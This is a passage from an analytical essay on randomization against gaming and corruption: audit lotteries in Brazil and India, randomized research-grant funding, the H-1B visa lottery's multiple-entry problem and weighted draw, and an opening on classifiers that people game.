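In May 2009 Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, told 120 municipalities that it would randomly select 30 of them for an audit a year later. Zamboni and Litschig studied the effects, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) summarize their results in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* The announcement raised the chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing procedures that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, raising the chance of an audit by 96 percentage points reduced missing spending by about 30%.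 The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things in different countries, but it fits Olken's guess that a moderate chance of an audit achieves much of the benefit. Neither experiment compared a random draw with a published list of the same length, which would have isolated the effect of randomness.

The CGU had been choosing municipalities by lottery since 2003. It held the draws in public alongside the national lottery, soon settled on 60 municipalities at a time, and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. A second random selection determined which federally funded projects they would inspect. A municipality's chance of being selected in a single draw averaged 1.3%, but with repeated draws, a mayor's chance of being audited during a full term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

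Avis and colleagues found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had already had an audit than in those the lottery was picking for the first time. Both groups faced the same odds of a new audit, so the comparison does not measure the corruption those odds were already preventing everywhere. The total effect of the lottery could be much larger than 8%.

If mayors had known the odds of being audited, a past audit should have made little lasting difference to their behavior. Avis and colleagues think mayors were partly guessing, because the number of draws varied from one to seven a year, and raised their guesses after seeing an audit. News of audits elsewhere had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, an additional audit of a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%.

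Punishment seems to have reduced corruption more than elections did. A past audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. In the researchers' model of how mayors and voters behave, the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, though this figure, unlike the 8%, depends on the model's assumptions. Ferraz and Finan (2008) had shown that voters used audit results to reward honest mayors and punish corrupt ones, but Avis and colleagues find less evidence that this explains the later decline.

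The closest thing to a comparison between random and predictable audits is between Brazil and Puerto Rico. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election briefly reduced municipal corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. Avis and colleagues point out that mayors in Brazil could not anticipate their audits, because a lottery chose them. That would fit the inspection game, but the two places differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

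### Choosing the auditor at random

Random audits are of little use if the auditor lies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants had to submit a pollution audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the client. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the required readings.

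Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years they randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

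Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and that only 7% exceeded it. Back-checks of the same plants found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors.

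The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

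The trial can't show how much random assignment contributed, because the plants received all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay off a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, an auditor would still be tempted to skip it. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else might have changed that year.

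Even the random assignment changed two things. Plants no longer chose their auditors, which a fixed rotation run by the regulator would also have achieved. The match also became hard to predict, so neither a plant nor a corrupt official could arrange it in advance.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing assignment by itself. In 2011 the country began to replace municipal auditors appointed by mayors with auditors assigned at random. The reform reached municipalities at different times, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compares those it had reached with those still waiting. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* finds that the reform broke the connections between mayors and auditors, and that municipalities had lasting improvements in their budget surpluses and debt repayments. The improvement was largest where the risk that mayors had captured their auditors was highest. It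 was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a sign that there may be a tradeoff between independence and expertise. Like the Gujarat trial, the reform doesn't show whether a fixed rotation would have worked as well as a random draw.

### Displacement

People who expect an audit may switch to misconduct it won't cover. The Indonesian auditors examined the accounts and the building site but didn't check whether workers were related to the officials in charge. Olken found that in villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of all households surveyed had such work.

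The officials may have been replacing theft with favors, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, which would have been good for the road. If trust was the reason, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but Olken found no significant increase in such hiring. He considers the evidence suggestive but not definitive. He also treats jobs for relatives as a less attractive substitute for stealing. If that is right, the villages still gained from the audits.

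Monitoring by ordinary villagers had a similar result. In some villages, Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Missing wages fell sharply, but missing materials, which made up most of the cost, did not. His explanation is that workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had much personal reason to complain about missing materials.

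The weakness in Gujarat was that plants knew the dates of the ordinary audits in advance, though not those of the back-checks, so they could run their filters or burn less fuel on audit days. This probably doesn't explain the fall in pollution, because the researchers measured that in a separate survey about six months after the last audits.

Brazil's second draw gives some protection against displacement, because a mayor can't know which projects the auditors will inspect. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) find that audited municipalities in Brazil provided the same level of public services with fewer workers, and hired less by discretion and more on merit. The changes began right away and lasted four to five years. Olken found almost the opposite, so displacement into jobs for friends and relatives doesn't seem to be inevitable.

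### When the odds fall

A government can weaken an audit lottery without rigging it by holding fewer draws. Brazil's draws are public, and Avis and colleagues cite research that found the CGU to be one of the most autonomous and least politicized federal agencies. But the number of draws depended on the federal budget. In some years the CGU audited as many as 400 municipalities, and in others it held only one draw.

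Avis and colleagues estimate that raising the perceived chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot run again. Lowering that chance should have roughly the opposite effect, though perhaps with a delay, since mayors would need time to notice.

The Brazilian rules also made the odds of an audit partly predictable. After an audit, a municipality was exempt from the next three to twelve draws, depending on the period. A mayor could therefore be sure of avoiding an audit for a while, much like a firm that isn't on the published list. But auditors examined spending from the previous three or four years, so they could still discover a theft from the exempt period later.

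Cheats can also adapt over time. Olken warns that villages may find it easier to bribe corruptible auditors if they deal with them repeatedly. He suggests rotating auditors often, or auditing less and punishing more. Duflo and colleagues also worry that in Gujarat, the people who do the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

As in Venice, much depends on who controls the draw. If an official could secretly leave an ally out, that ally would run no risk of being audited, however many audits took place. Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015 and used software to make the draw, so that neither auditors nor regulators could choose who audited a plant. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed amount for their audits.

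In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause allows auditors to take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can still choose some of their auditors or bargain over fees, the national system will lack some of the measures that Duflo and colleagues thought random assignment needed to work.

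## Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have turned to lotteries partly to reduce wasted effort, whereas Athens used its draw against bribery and Brazil used its audits against theft. Scientists who compete for grants spend time on whatever makes their proposals look better than their rivals', whether or not it improves the research. The funder has no use for the proposals once it has chosen among them, so much of this effort is wasted. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey of leading American universities in which academics spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals.

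### The contest model

Gross and Bergstrom borrow their model from the economic theory of contests, in which people spend effort or money for a chance to win a prize. Each scientist has an idea of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. The funder can't observe *v*, so it ranks the proposals by their strength, *x*. The payline, *p*, is the fraction of scientists it can fund.

Writing takes time away from science, and *c*(*v*, *x*) is the value of the science lost. This cost is higher for stronger proposals and lower for better ideas, which are easier to write up well. Writing also sharpens the scientist's thinking, so she recovers a fraction *k* of the cost. Winning may bring her private rewards, *v*₀, such as a promotion, which are worth nothing to the funder. She chooses the strength that maximizes

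(*v*₀ + *v*) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

where *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins.

The model is easiest to follow if the panel judges strength perfectly. Consider the scientist whose idea is exactly at the payline. If a winning proposal took less effort than the grant was worth to her, people with slightly worse ideas would also find it worthwhile to compete, and the winners would have to write stronger proposals to stay ahead. This stops only when a winning proposal takes as much effort as the grant is worth to her. Scientists with worse ideas then don't compete, while those with better ideas all write equally strong proposals and win. They still gain from competing, but the gain shrinks as the payline falls. When only one of many scientists can win, the effort of writing cancels out the whole value of the grant.

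In a lottery, a larger fraction *q* qualifies, and the funder draws the winners at random from that pool. Qualifying brings only a *p*/*q* chance of a grant, so it is worth less effort, and the scientist who just qualifies has a less valuable idea. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the value and the waste per funded project then depend only on *q*, however few grants there are.

The table applies the model to the paper's example values, assuming perfect judging and no private rewards. Ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, and good ones are rare. In both columns, the funder can support 15 of every 100 scientists.

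| | Fund the top 15% | Draw 15% from the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Science lost to writing, per funded project | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain per funded project | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Cost of writing for a scientist with an idea worth 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The lottery funds worse projects on average, but it saves enough writing time to leave science better off. Three times as many people write proposals, but each spends far less time on theirs.

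Applicants still have to reach the bar for entering the lottery, so much of their remaining effort goes into that. If panels judged perfectly, nobody would gain by exceeding the bar. Real panels make mistakes, so an applicant near the bar can improve her chances with more polish, but one safely above it gains almost nothing. Gross and Bergstrom point out that imperfect judging also limits waste in an ordinary contest, because applicants gain little by perfecting a strong proposal if the panel can't tell it from other strong ones. In their model, private rewards increase waste by making everyone work harder without changing who wins, and can turn the whole program into a net loss for science.

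The model assumes a fixed set of applicants and ideas. Under that assumption, the numbers in the table imply that a funder would do better still by giving grants to scientists at random, without proposals. This would fund projects worth 0.5 on average and waste nothing. In practice, a funder that gave away money this way would soon attract many people with nothing worth funding.

The direct evidence for the model is anecdotal. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application, and researchers then spent more time on applications. The model predicts this, because applicants' effort depends on the value and number of grants, regardless of the form. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) objects that scientists who compete also develop and share ideas, which may benefit others even when the application fails. Gross and Bergstrom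 count the benefit to the applicant's own thinking but not this wider benefit. If the wider benefit is large, a lottery saves less than the table suggests.

### Where funders put the draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to use a lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Its Explorer Grants provide up to NZ$150,000 for research that might transform a field. Under the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), three assessors who don't know the applicants' names check whether each proposal is potentially transformative, viable and likely to advance Māori health. They don't score the proposals. The council puts those that a majority judges to meet all three criteria in random order, then offers money from the top of the list until it runs out.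 The council still makes the final decision and considers government priorities, so the draw doesn't fully determine who gets funded.

The British Academy has used a similar method since 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, worth up to £10,000. Assessors decide only whether a proposal is good enough to fund, and the grants are then awarded by a random draw among those that pass.

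The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses chance much more sparingly. Its panels first grade and rank proposals. If the money runs out partway through a group of equally good proposals, the SNSF may draw lots among them or fund none of them, according to its *Evaluation procedure*. The University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* describes how staff draw capsules from a transparent bowl on film, and how applicants learn from the decision letter if a draw settled their case. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reported that lots had decided only 4.5% of project applications.

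In 2023, a German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching reversed the usual order by holding a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied this program, Freiraum, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Applicants submit a summary of up to 1,500 characters, and a lottery picks 500 applicants to write full proposals, which reviewers then judge in the normal way. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, by contrast, used a lottery to break ties after peer review. Gross and Bergstrom list it among the early funders that used partial lotteries to support riskier, more exploratory research.

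### What the evaluations measured

Luebber and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on effort. In 2024, applicants reported that a summary took them and their collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal about 72. From these reports, the researchers estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million, 68% less than the €13.1 million it would have cost if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The €13.1 million figure is hypothetical because it relies on applicants' answers about whether they would have applied without the lottery. Fewer than one in five applicants responded to either survey.

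Based on the reported averages, the 6,033 short summaries took about 65,000 hours in total, roughly twice the total for the 461 full proposals that followed.

British Academy applicants write their full proposals before the draw, so the lottery can save them less work. The Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* says only that the Academy believes the lottery will reduce the burden on applicants, because a proposal that passes the threshold needs no further polishing. The effect on assessors is also uncertain. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Assessors would have to spend about 45% less time on each application just to keep their total workload from rising.

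The evidence on who applies is better. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two other British Academy schemes before and after the switch. They found about 500 additional applicants a year and a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers, whose share of applications went from 13% to 19% and whose share of awards went from 11% to 17%. Since the gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points, this group's gains seem to have come mainly from more people applying. For all non-white applicants together, interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) show the gap narrowing from six points to one, as their share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to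 34%.

In the Freiraum program, women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47% when the foundation introduced a lottery. But the foundation had previously accepted proposals for review on a first-come, first-served basis, so the increase is weak evidence of how the lottery compares with ordinary peer review.

A lottery held after peer review can do little about bias in how reviewers sorted the proposals. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals and then draws from the next tier. *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'* (2025), an analysis by the council's parent body, UK Research and Innovation, found that award rates were still higher for men, white applicants and those who declared no disability, by about 2, 9 and 7 percentage points respectively. These gaps were smaller than under the previous schemes, but none of the differences was statistically significant.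 Luck also accounted for some of the improvement, since a more typical draw would have left gaps of about 4, 12 and 8 points.

Nobody has yet shown how these lotteries affect the quality of research. Reviewers in Germany said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but Luebber and colleagues could not read the proposals themselves. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years and it needs more time to see the results.

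### How much merit does a draw ignore?

A lottery makes no use of what reviewers know about which qualifying proposals are best, though that may not be much. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants in which reviewers' rankings were barely better than chance at separating grants that led to a highly cited paper from those that didn't. In Australia, 59% of 620 successful grants would sometimes have failed with a different set of reviewers.

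Such studies usually have results only for the projects that won funding, so they can't show how well reviewers judged the rest. Wang avoids this problem by studying 10,625 papers that a major machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which other researchers later cited. The rejected papers with the highest average scores received more citations than papers chosen by lottery from all the rejected ones, so reviewers' scores were informative even about work they had turned down.

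This result is evidence against lotteries with very wide pools, but weaker evidence against the lotteries in use. Wang's lottery included the weakest rejected papers, whereas most funders draw only from proposals that reviewers consider good enough. A finished paper is also probably easier to judge than a plan. When extra money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants below its usual cutoff, their citation impact per dollar did not differ significantly from that of grants above it.

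A funder can limit the loss by drawing only among proposals it cannot rank against each other, as the SNSF does. But if chance decides fewer than one application in twenty, applicants still have almost as much reason to polish their proposals. Widening the pool saves more effort but discards more information. Gross and Bergstrom suggest a compromise in which reviewers sort proposals into a few tiers and the better tiers get better odds. In their calculations, both the waste and the average value of projects fall between those of a contest and a simple lottery.

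### Do people object to chance?

Applicants' opinions of lotteries vary by criterion. In the Freiraum survey, 49.6% preferred the lottery-first method overall and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. Most (84%) favored the lottery for the amount of work, but only 35% favored it for fairness and 25% for the quality of the funded projects. New Zealand's Explorer applicants were more positive, favoring randomization by about two to one in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Both groups had chosen to apply to a scheme with a lottery, so they may like lotteries more than other researchers do.

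In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2022) tested this aversion with real money. They asked 1,324 online workers to vote on how to choose which half of their group would receive a bonus. One option was always a bet on the digits of a state lottery. When the alternative was a form of rock-paper-scissors or a contest to guess which paintings one of the researchers preferred, 61% voted against the lottery. These contests were just as unpredictable, but people could see them as rewarding skill. When the alternative was a plainly arbitrary computer procedure, only 43% voted against the lottery. Participants also accepted the lottery more readily if they could choose their own bets.

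The title comes from Elster, who argued that people prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits. Detailed rankings of nearly equal proposals may be partly such a ritual, but an openly random decision may be easier on those who lose. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, gave anecdotal support for this, telling Times Higher Education that unsuccessful applicants could now report to their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost only in the draw.

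### Cheap entries and AI-written applications

A lottery that makes applying easier may attract so many applicants that it loses some of the effort it saved. Munger argues in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that once applications resemble a lottery, everyone has an incentive to submit as many as possible. Lotteries therefore need limits on entry. New Zealand allows one Explorer application per lead researcher. The German foundation removes identical or very similar entries from the same group. The British Academy allows a failed proposal to be resubmitted once, and from its 2026–27 round the applicant must skip a round first. A proposal that passed the threshold but lost the draw can be resubmitted unchanged, but it has to pass the threshold again.

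AI has made it easier to apply for grants, whether or not the funder uses a lottery. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives figures that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon gathered from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Rees and Wilsdon think AI caused a significant part of the growth, though probably not all of it. Wilsdon said that early data for 2026 showed even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

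This is a problem for the quality bar as well as for the reviewers' workload. In the contest model, reviewers can learn something about an idea from its proposal because people with weak ideas don't find it worthwhile to write them up well. If an AI agent can produce a convincing proposal with little effort from the applicant, writing up a weak idea well becomes worthwhile too. Most applicants could then clear a bar based on written proposals, and a lottery among those who cleared it would be close to a lottery among all applicants.

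Large funders have mostly responded with caps and changes to how they review:

- The US National Institutes of Health has limited each lead investigator to six applications a year since September 2025. It also refuses to treat applications that AI has substantially developed as the applicant's original work, according to Ohio State University.
- The European Research Council tried to make unsuccessful applicants wait an extra year before reapplying. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, explained that the system had worked efficiently when each panel handled 50 to 150 proposals, but that some panels now faced more than 250. The council withdrew most of the change within two weeks, after more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, as The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission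 rules* reports.
- UK Research and Innovation introduced eight measures in October 2026. According to UKRI, they include working with universities to limit applications, early rejection by staff, interviews for riskier awards and a trial of AI-assisted assessment. None of the eight is a lottery, although NERC already uses one.

Rees and Wilsdon consider bans on AI-written applications unenforceable. They want funders to put less weight on written proposals and more on researchers, their teams and their past work. This would make a polished proposal less valuable, but it could favor people who are already successful. Gross and Bergstrom warn that Goodhart's law applies to past results too if they become the target.

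A lottery before review would at least limit the reviewers' workload, since the German foundation invites about 500 full proposals however many people enter. But if AI-written summaries brought in 60,000 entries instead of 6,000, only one entrant in 120 would get to write a full proposal. The rule against near-identical entries would also be harder to enforce, because an AI system can easily describe the same project in many ways.

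## The H-1B visa lottery and multiple entries

Cheap entries have distorted the annual lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers in the United States temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap. Demand has exceeded the cap for more than a decade, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), chooses by lottery.

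### A $10 entry

Before 2020, employers had to prepare a full petition for each worker before they knew whether it would be selected. DHS replaced this requirement with a short electronic registration. An employer gave basic information about itself and the worker, paid $10, and prepared the full petition only if the registration was selected. This avoided much the same kind of wasted effort that Gross and Bergstrom describe in grant contests, but it also made entering the lottery very cheap.

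Each employer could register a worker only once. But any number of employers could register the same worker, and USCIS drew registrations, so a worker with four registrations had four chances. If each entry wins with probability *p*, independently of the others, a person with *k* entries wins at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 25%, a person with one entry has a 25% chance of being selected. The chance rises to 44% with two entries, 68% with four and 94% with ten. These figures treat entries as independent, which is not quite true of a real draw, but the error is tiny in a pool of hundreds of thousands.

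The real results were close to the formula. In a proposed rule of October 2023, DHS published selection rates by number of registrations. These are the figures for the first draw for fiscal year 2023, which took place in spring 2022:

| Registrations for the same person | People | Share selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307,483 | 26% |
| 2 | 25,418 | 41% |
| 3 | 10,060 | 55% |
| 4 | 5,106 | 66% |
| 5 to 9 | 6,833 | 81% |
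| 10 or more | 2,322 | 97% |

The selection rates for people with two, three and four registrations all fit a chance of 23% to 24% per entry. People with a single registration had a slightly higher rate, perhaps because more of them had American advanced degrees, which put them in a second pool.

Extra entries lowered the odds for people with only one registration. USCIS selected 108,466 of the 357,222 people in that draw, or 30%. If it had selected the same number but given each person equal odds, people with one registration would have had a 30% chance instead of 26%. This gave them a reason to find a second employer too. If everyone had done so, nobody's odds would have improved, and they would all have paid for two entries.

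### Evidence of collusion

A worker could legally have several registrations, and a sought-after engineer might well have several real job offers. But employers were not allowed to work together to improve a worker's odds. Before the fiscal 2023 draw, USCIS began requiring them to certify under penalty of perjury that they had not done this and that the job offer was legitimate.

The number of people with more than one registration rose from 13,443 in fiscal 2021 to 49,739 in fiscal 2023, and the most registrations for any one person rose from 18 to 83. DHS described a group of 13 companies that kept registering the same people. For fiscal 2023, each company registered between 526 and 563 workers, and nearly all of those workers were also registered by at least one other company in the group. These workers averaged more than 14 registrations each. The group won 2,510 selections but filed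 only 107 petitions.

Unfiled petitions do not prove fraud by themselves. Someone who wins three times usually needs only one petition, so the filing rate per win is always low for people with several winning entries. That explains part of the gap DHS reported for fiscal 2023, when employers filed petitions for 89% of winning registrations for people with a single entry, but for only 30% where a person had won more than once. It probably doesn't explain the low filing rate at the 13 companies. If they were registering roughly the same 550 people, each person won between four and five times on average. One petition per person would have meant a filing rate of about 22%, but the actual rate was 4%. Some workers may have gone to companies outside the group, but DHS had good reason to suspect that many of the offers were not genuine.

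USCIS investigated, denied and revoked petitions, and referred cases for criminal prosecution. But DHS conceded that pursuing offenders took time, and decided that changing the draw so that extra entries gave no advantage would be more effective.

### Drawing people instead of registrations

The new rule, DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), took effect in time for the fiscal 2025 draw. USCIS now enters each person once, no matter how many employers register them. If that person is selected, every employer that registered them may file a petition, so someone with several real offers can choose which to accept.

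USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) gives the figures before and after the change. They exclude invalid registrations, such as those with failed payments.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with more than one | Share of registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
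| 2025 (first draw by person) | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

Registrations for people who had more than one fell by 88% in the first year of the new system. The registration fee can't explain this drop, because it did not rise from $10 to $215 until the fiscal 2026 draw. Fear of prosecution may have contributed, and USCIS credits both its investigations and the new rule. The number of people with exactly one registration rose from about 350,000 to 423,000, as we would expect if many people who had used several entries now used one.

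Even a $215 fee would probably have been a weak deterrent under the old rule. If each entry had a 25% chance of winning, a second registration would raise a person's chance of a visa by 19 percentage points, and many employers would pay $215 for that.

A uniform draw gives an equal chance to whatever its rules count as one entry. Before 2024, the H-1B lottery counted each registration as an entry, so people with several registrations had better chances than people with one. Exploiting this only required adding registrations to the pool, whereas Elster's bribers would have needed to rig the draw or learn its outcome in advance. A quantilizer's draw could be distorted in the same way if near-identical actions each count separately in its base distribution.

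Counting people requires a reliable way to tell them apart. DHS identifies each worker by passport or travel document number, and forbids registering one person under two documents. Some commenters on a later rule alleged that staffing companies were altering passport numbers to enter the same worker repeatedly. DHS replied that employers must later submit evidence of the passport used at registration, and that USCIS can deny the petition if the numbers don't match. A false number might therefore get a registration into the draw, but it should not lead to a visa.

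The change also raised a legal question about what counts as an entry. Immigration law requires USCIS to issue these visas in the order employers file petitions. One commenter argued that several petitions for the same worker should therefore bring several chances. DHS cited two federal court decisions in response. *Walker Macy v. USCIS* (2017) found that the law does not specify how to handle petitions that arrive at the same time, and *Liu v. Mayorkas* (2022) held that a registration is not a petition.

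### Extra entries for higher pay

After making each person's chances equal, DHS deliberately made them unequal again. Its *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, ties a worker's number of entries to the offered salary. Government wage surveys define four wage levels for each occupation in each area. A worker whose offered salary reaches only the lowest level gets one entry, and one whose salary reaches the highest gets four.

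DHS argues that Congress created the program to help employers find highly skilled workers, and that a purely random draw does not favor those workers. DHS uses pay relative to others in the same occupation and area as a proxy for skill. It also wants to discourage employers from using the program to fill low-paid jobs at the expense of American workers.

An earlier rule, DHS's *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (January 2021), would have removed most of the randomness by ranking registrations by wage level and selecting from the top down. DHS expected this to leave workers at the lowest level little or no chance of selection. A federal court in California struck the rule down that September because DHS had issued it improperly, and the court did not decide the other objections. The weighted lottery is a compromise that favors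 higher-paid workers but leaves everyone some chance.

According to the National Law Review, DHS projected these chances of selection:

| Wage level | Entries | Projected chance |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15.29% |
| II | 2 | 30.58% |
| III | 3 | 45.87% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61.16% |

An equal draw would have given everyone about a 29.59% chance. The DHS projections are exact multiples of 15.29%, which overstates the effect of the weights, because a person who wins twice still gets only one visa. By the formula above, a person with four entries at 15.29% each would win about 49% of the time. The true odds at the four levels should therefore be somewhat closer together than projected.

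### The first weighted draw

USCIS held the first weighted draw in March 2026, for fiscal 2027. The Miami Herald's *H-1B Visa Applications Drop 38 Percent as USCIS Favors Master's Degrees* (2026) reports that registrations fell by 38.5%, to 211,600. Of those selected, 17.7% were at the lowest wage level and 71.5% had American advanced degrees, up from 57% a year earlier. USCIS presented these figures as proof that mass, low-wage registrations had ended.

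In September 2025 the Trump administration had also imposed a $100,000 charge on H-1B workers hired from abroad. Immigration lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) said the charge was the main reason the pool had shrunk. The charge would also have increased the share of winners with American degrees, since many foreign graduates of American universities were already in the country. Several law firms reported that well over half of their clients' workers won, compared with about a third in earlier years. Weights matter less when odds are this high, because even a worker with a single entry has a good chance.

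The weighted lottery seems to have met less legal resistance than the version that ranked workers. *No Lawsuits Filed Against Weighted H-1B Lottery* (2026), a law firm's article from March, reports that nobody had sued yet, mainly because they feared government retaliation. Opponents could still argue that the law requires equal odds. By contrast, a federal judge voided the $100,000 charge in June 2026, according to CBS News, and Ramesh (2026), in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, reports that a second judge had blocked it by October 1. If the charge ends permanently, more employers may register workers from abroad, which would make the weights matter more in the next draw, due in March 2027.

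### Inflating the wage level

Under an equal draw, an employer had no reason to care which wage level a job fell into. Now a small raise that lifts a salary over a threshold adds an entry, while a larger raise within the same level adds none. Commenters on the proposal predicted that salaries would bunch just above the thresholds.

If employers actually pay the higher salaries, this serves one of DHS's aims, which is to stop the program from holding down wages. But a raise does not make a worker more skilled. The National Immigration Forum's *H1B Weighted Selection Process* (2026) warns that employers may feel pressure to raise wages mainly to improve their odds.

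An employer can also move a job up a level without paying more. Many jobs fit more than one official occupation code, and the same salary may reach a higher level under a code with lower typical pay. The level also depends on location. In an example from the law firm Clark Hill's *FY2027 H-1B Cap Preparation Following Recent H-1B Program Updates*, a mechanical engineer earning $160,000 gets four entries, but only three if the job is split between Austin and the more expensive Santa Clara.

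DHS included several safeguards against this:

- If a job has several locations, the one with the lowest wage level counts.
- If several employers register the same person, the lowest of their wage levels counts. A second job offer used to improve a worker's odds, but now it can only leave them unchanged or make them worse.
- The petition must match the registration's occupation code and support its wage level, and USCIS can deny a later petition that lowers the pay if it concludes that the employer was trying to improve the odds unfairly.

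These checks come after the draw, because USCIS does not examine registrations when employers submit them. It can cancel a dishonest winner's visa, but by then an honest entrant may have lost. Some of the behavior is legal. DHS accepts that an employer may raise a job's wage level by moving it to a lower-wage area at the same salary, as long as the worker really works there. Whether a later move back counts as gaming depends on the facts of each case.

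Connor O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, told Newsweek that the weighted draw had shifted visas only modestly towards higher-skilled applicants. He wants Congress to replace it with a ranking by salary. Employers would then gain no advantage from choosing a convenient occupation code or a cheaper city, because only salary would count. But the ranking would favor highly paid occupations and expensive cities, and employers just below the cutoff would have a strong reason to offer a little more.

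## Randomized decisions by machine-learning classifiers

Many banks, universities and employers that use machine learning rely on a classifier, a program that takes facts about a person, called features, and decides whether to accept or reject that person. Like a visa program that ranks workers by salary, a classifier can give people a reason to push themselves over a cutoff. People who know roughly how the classifier decides can change their features to get accepted. For example, a borrower might open extra credit cards to raise a credit score without becoming any more likely to repay.

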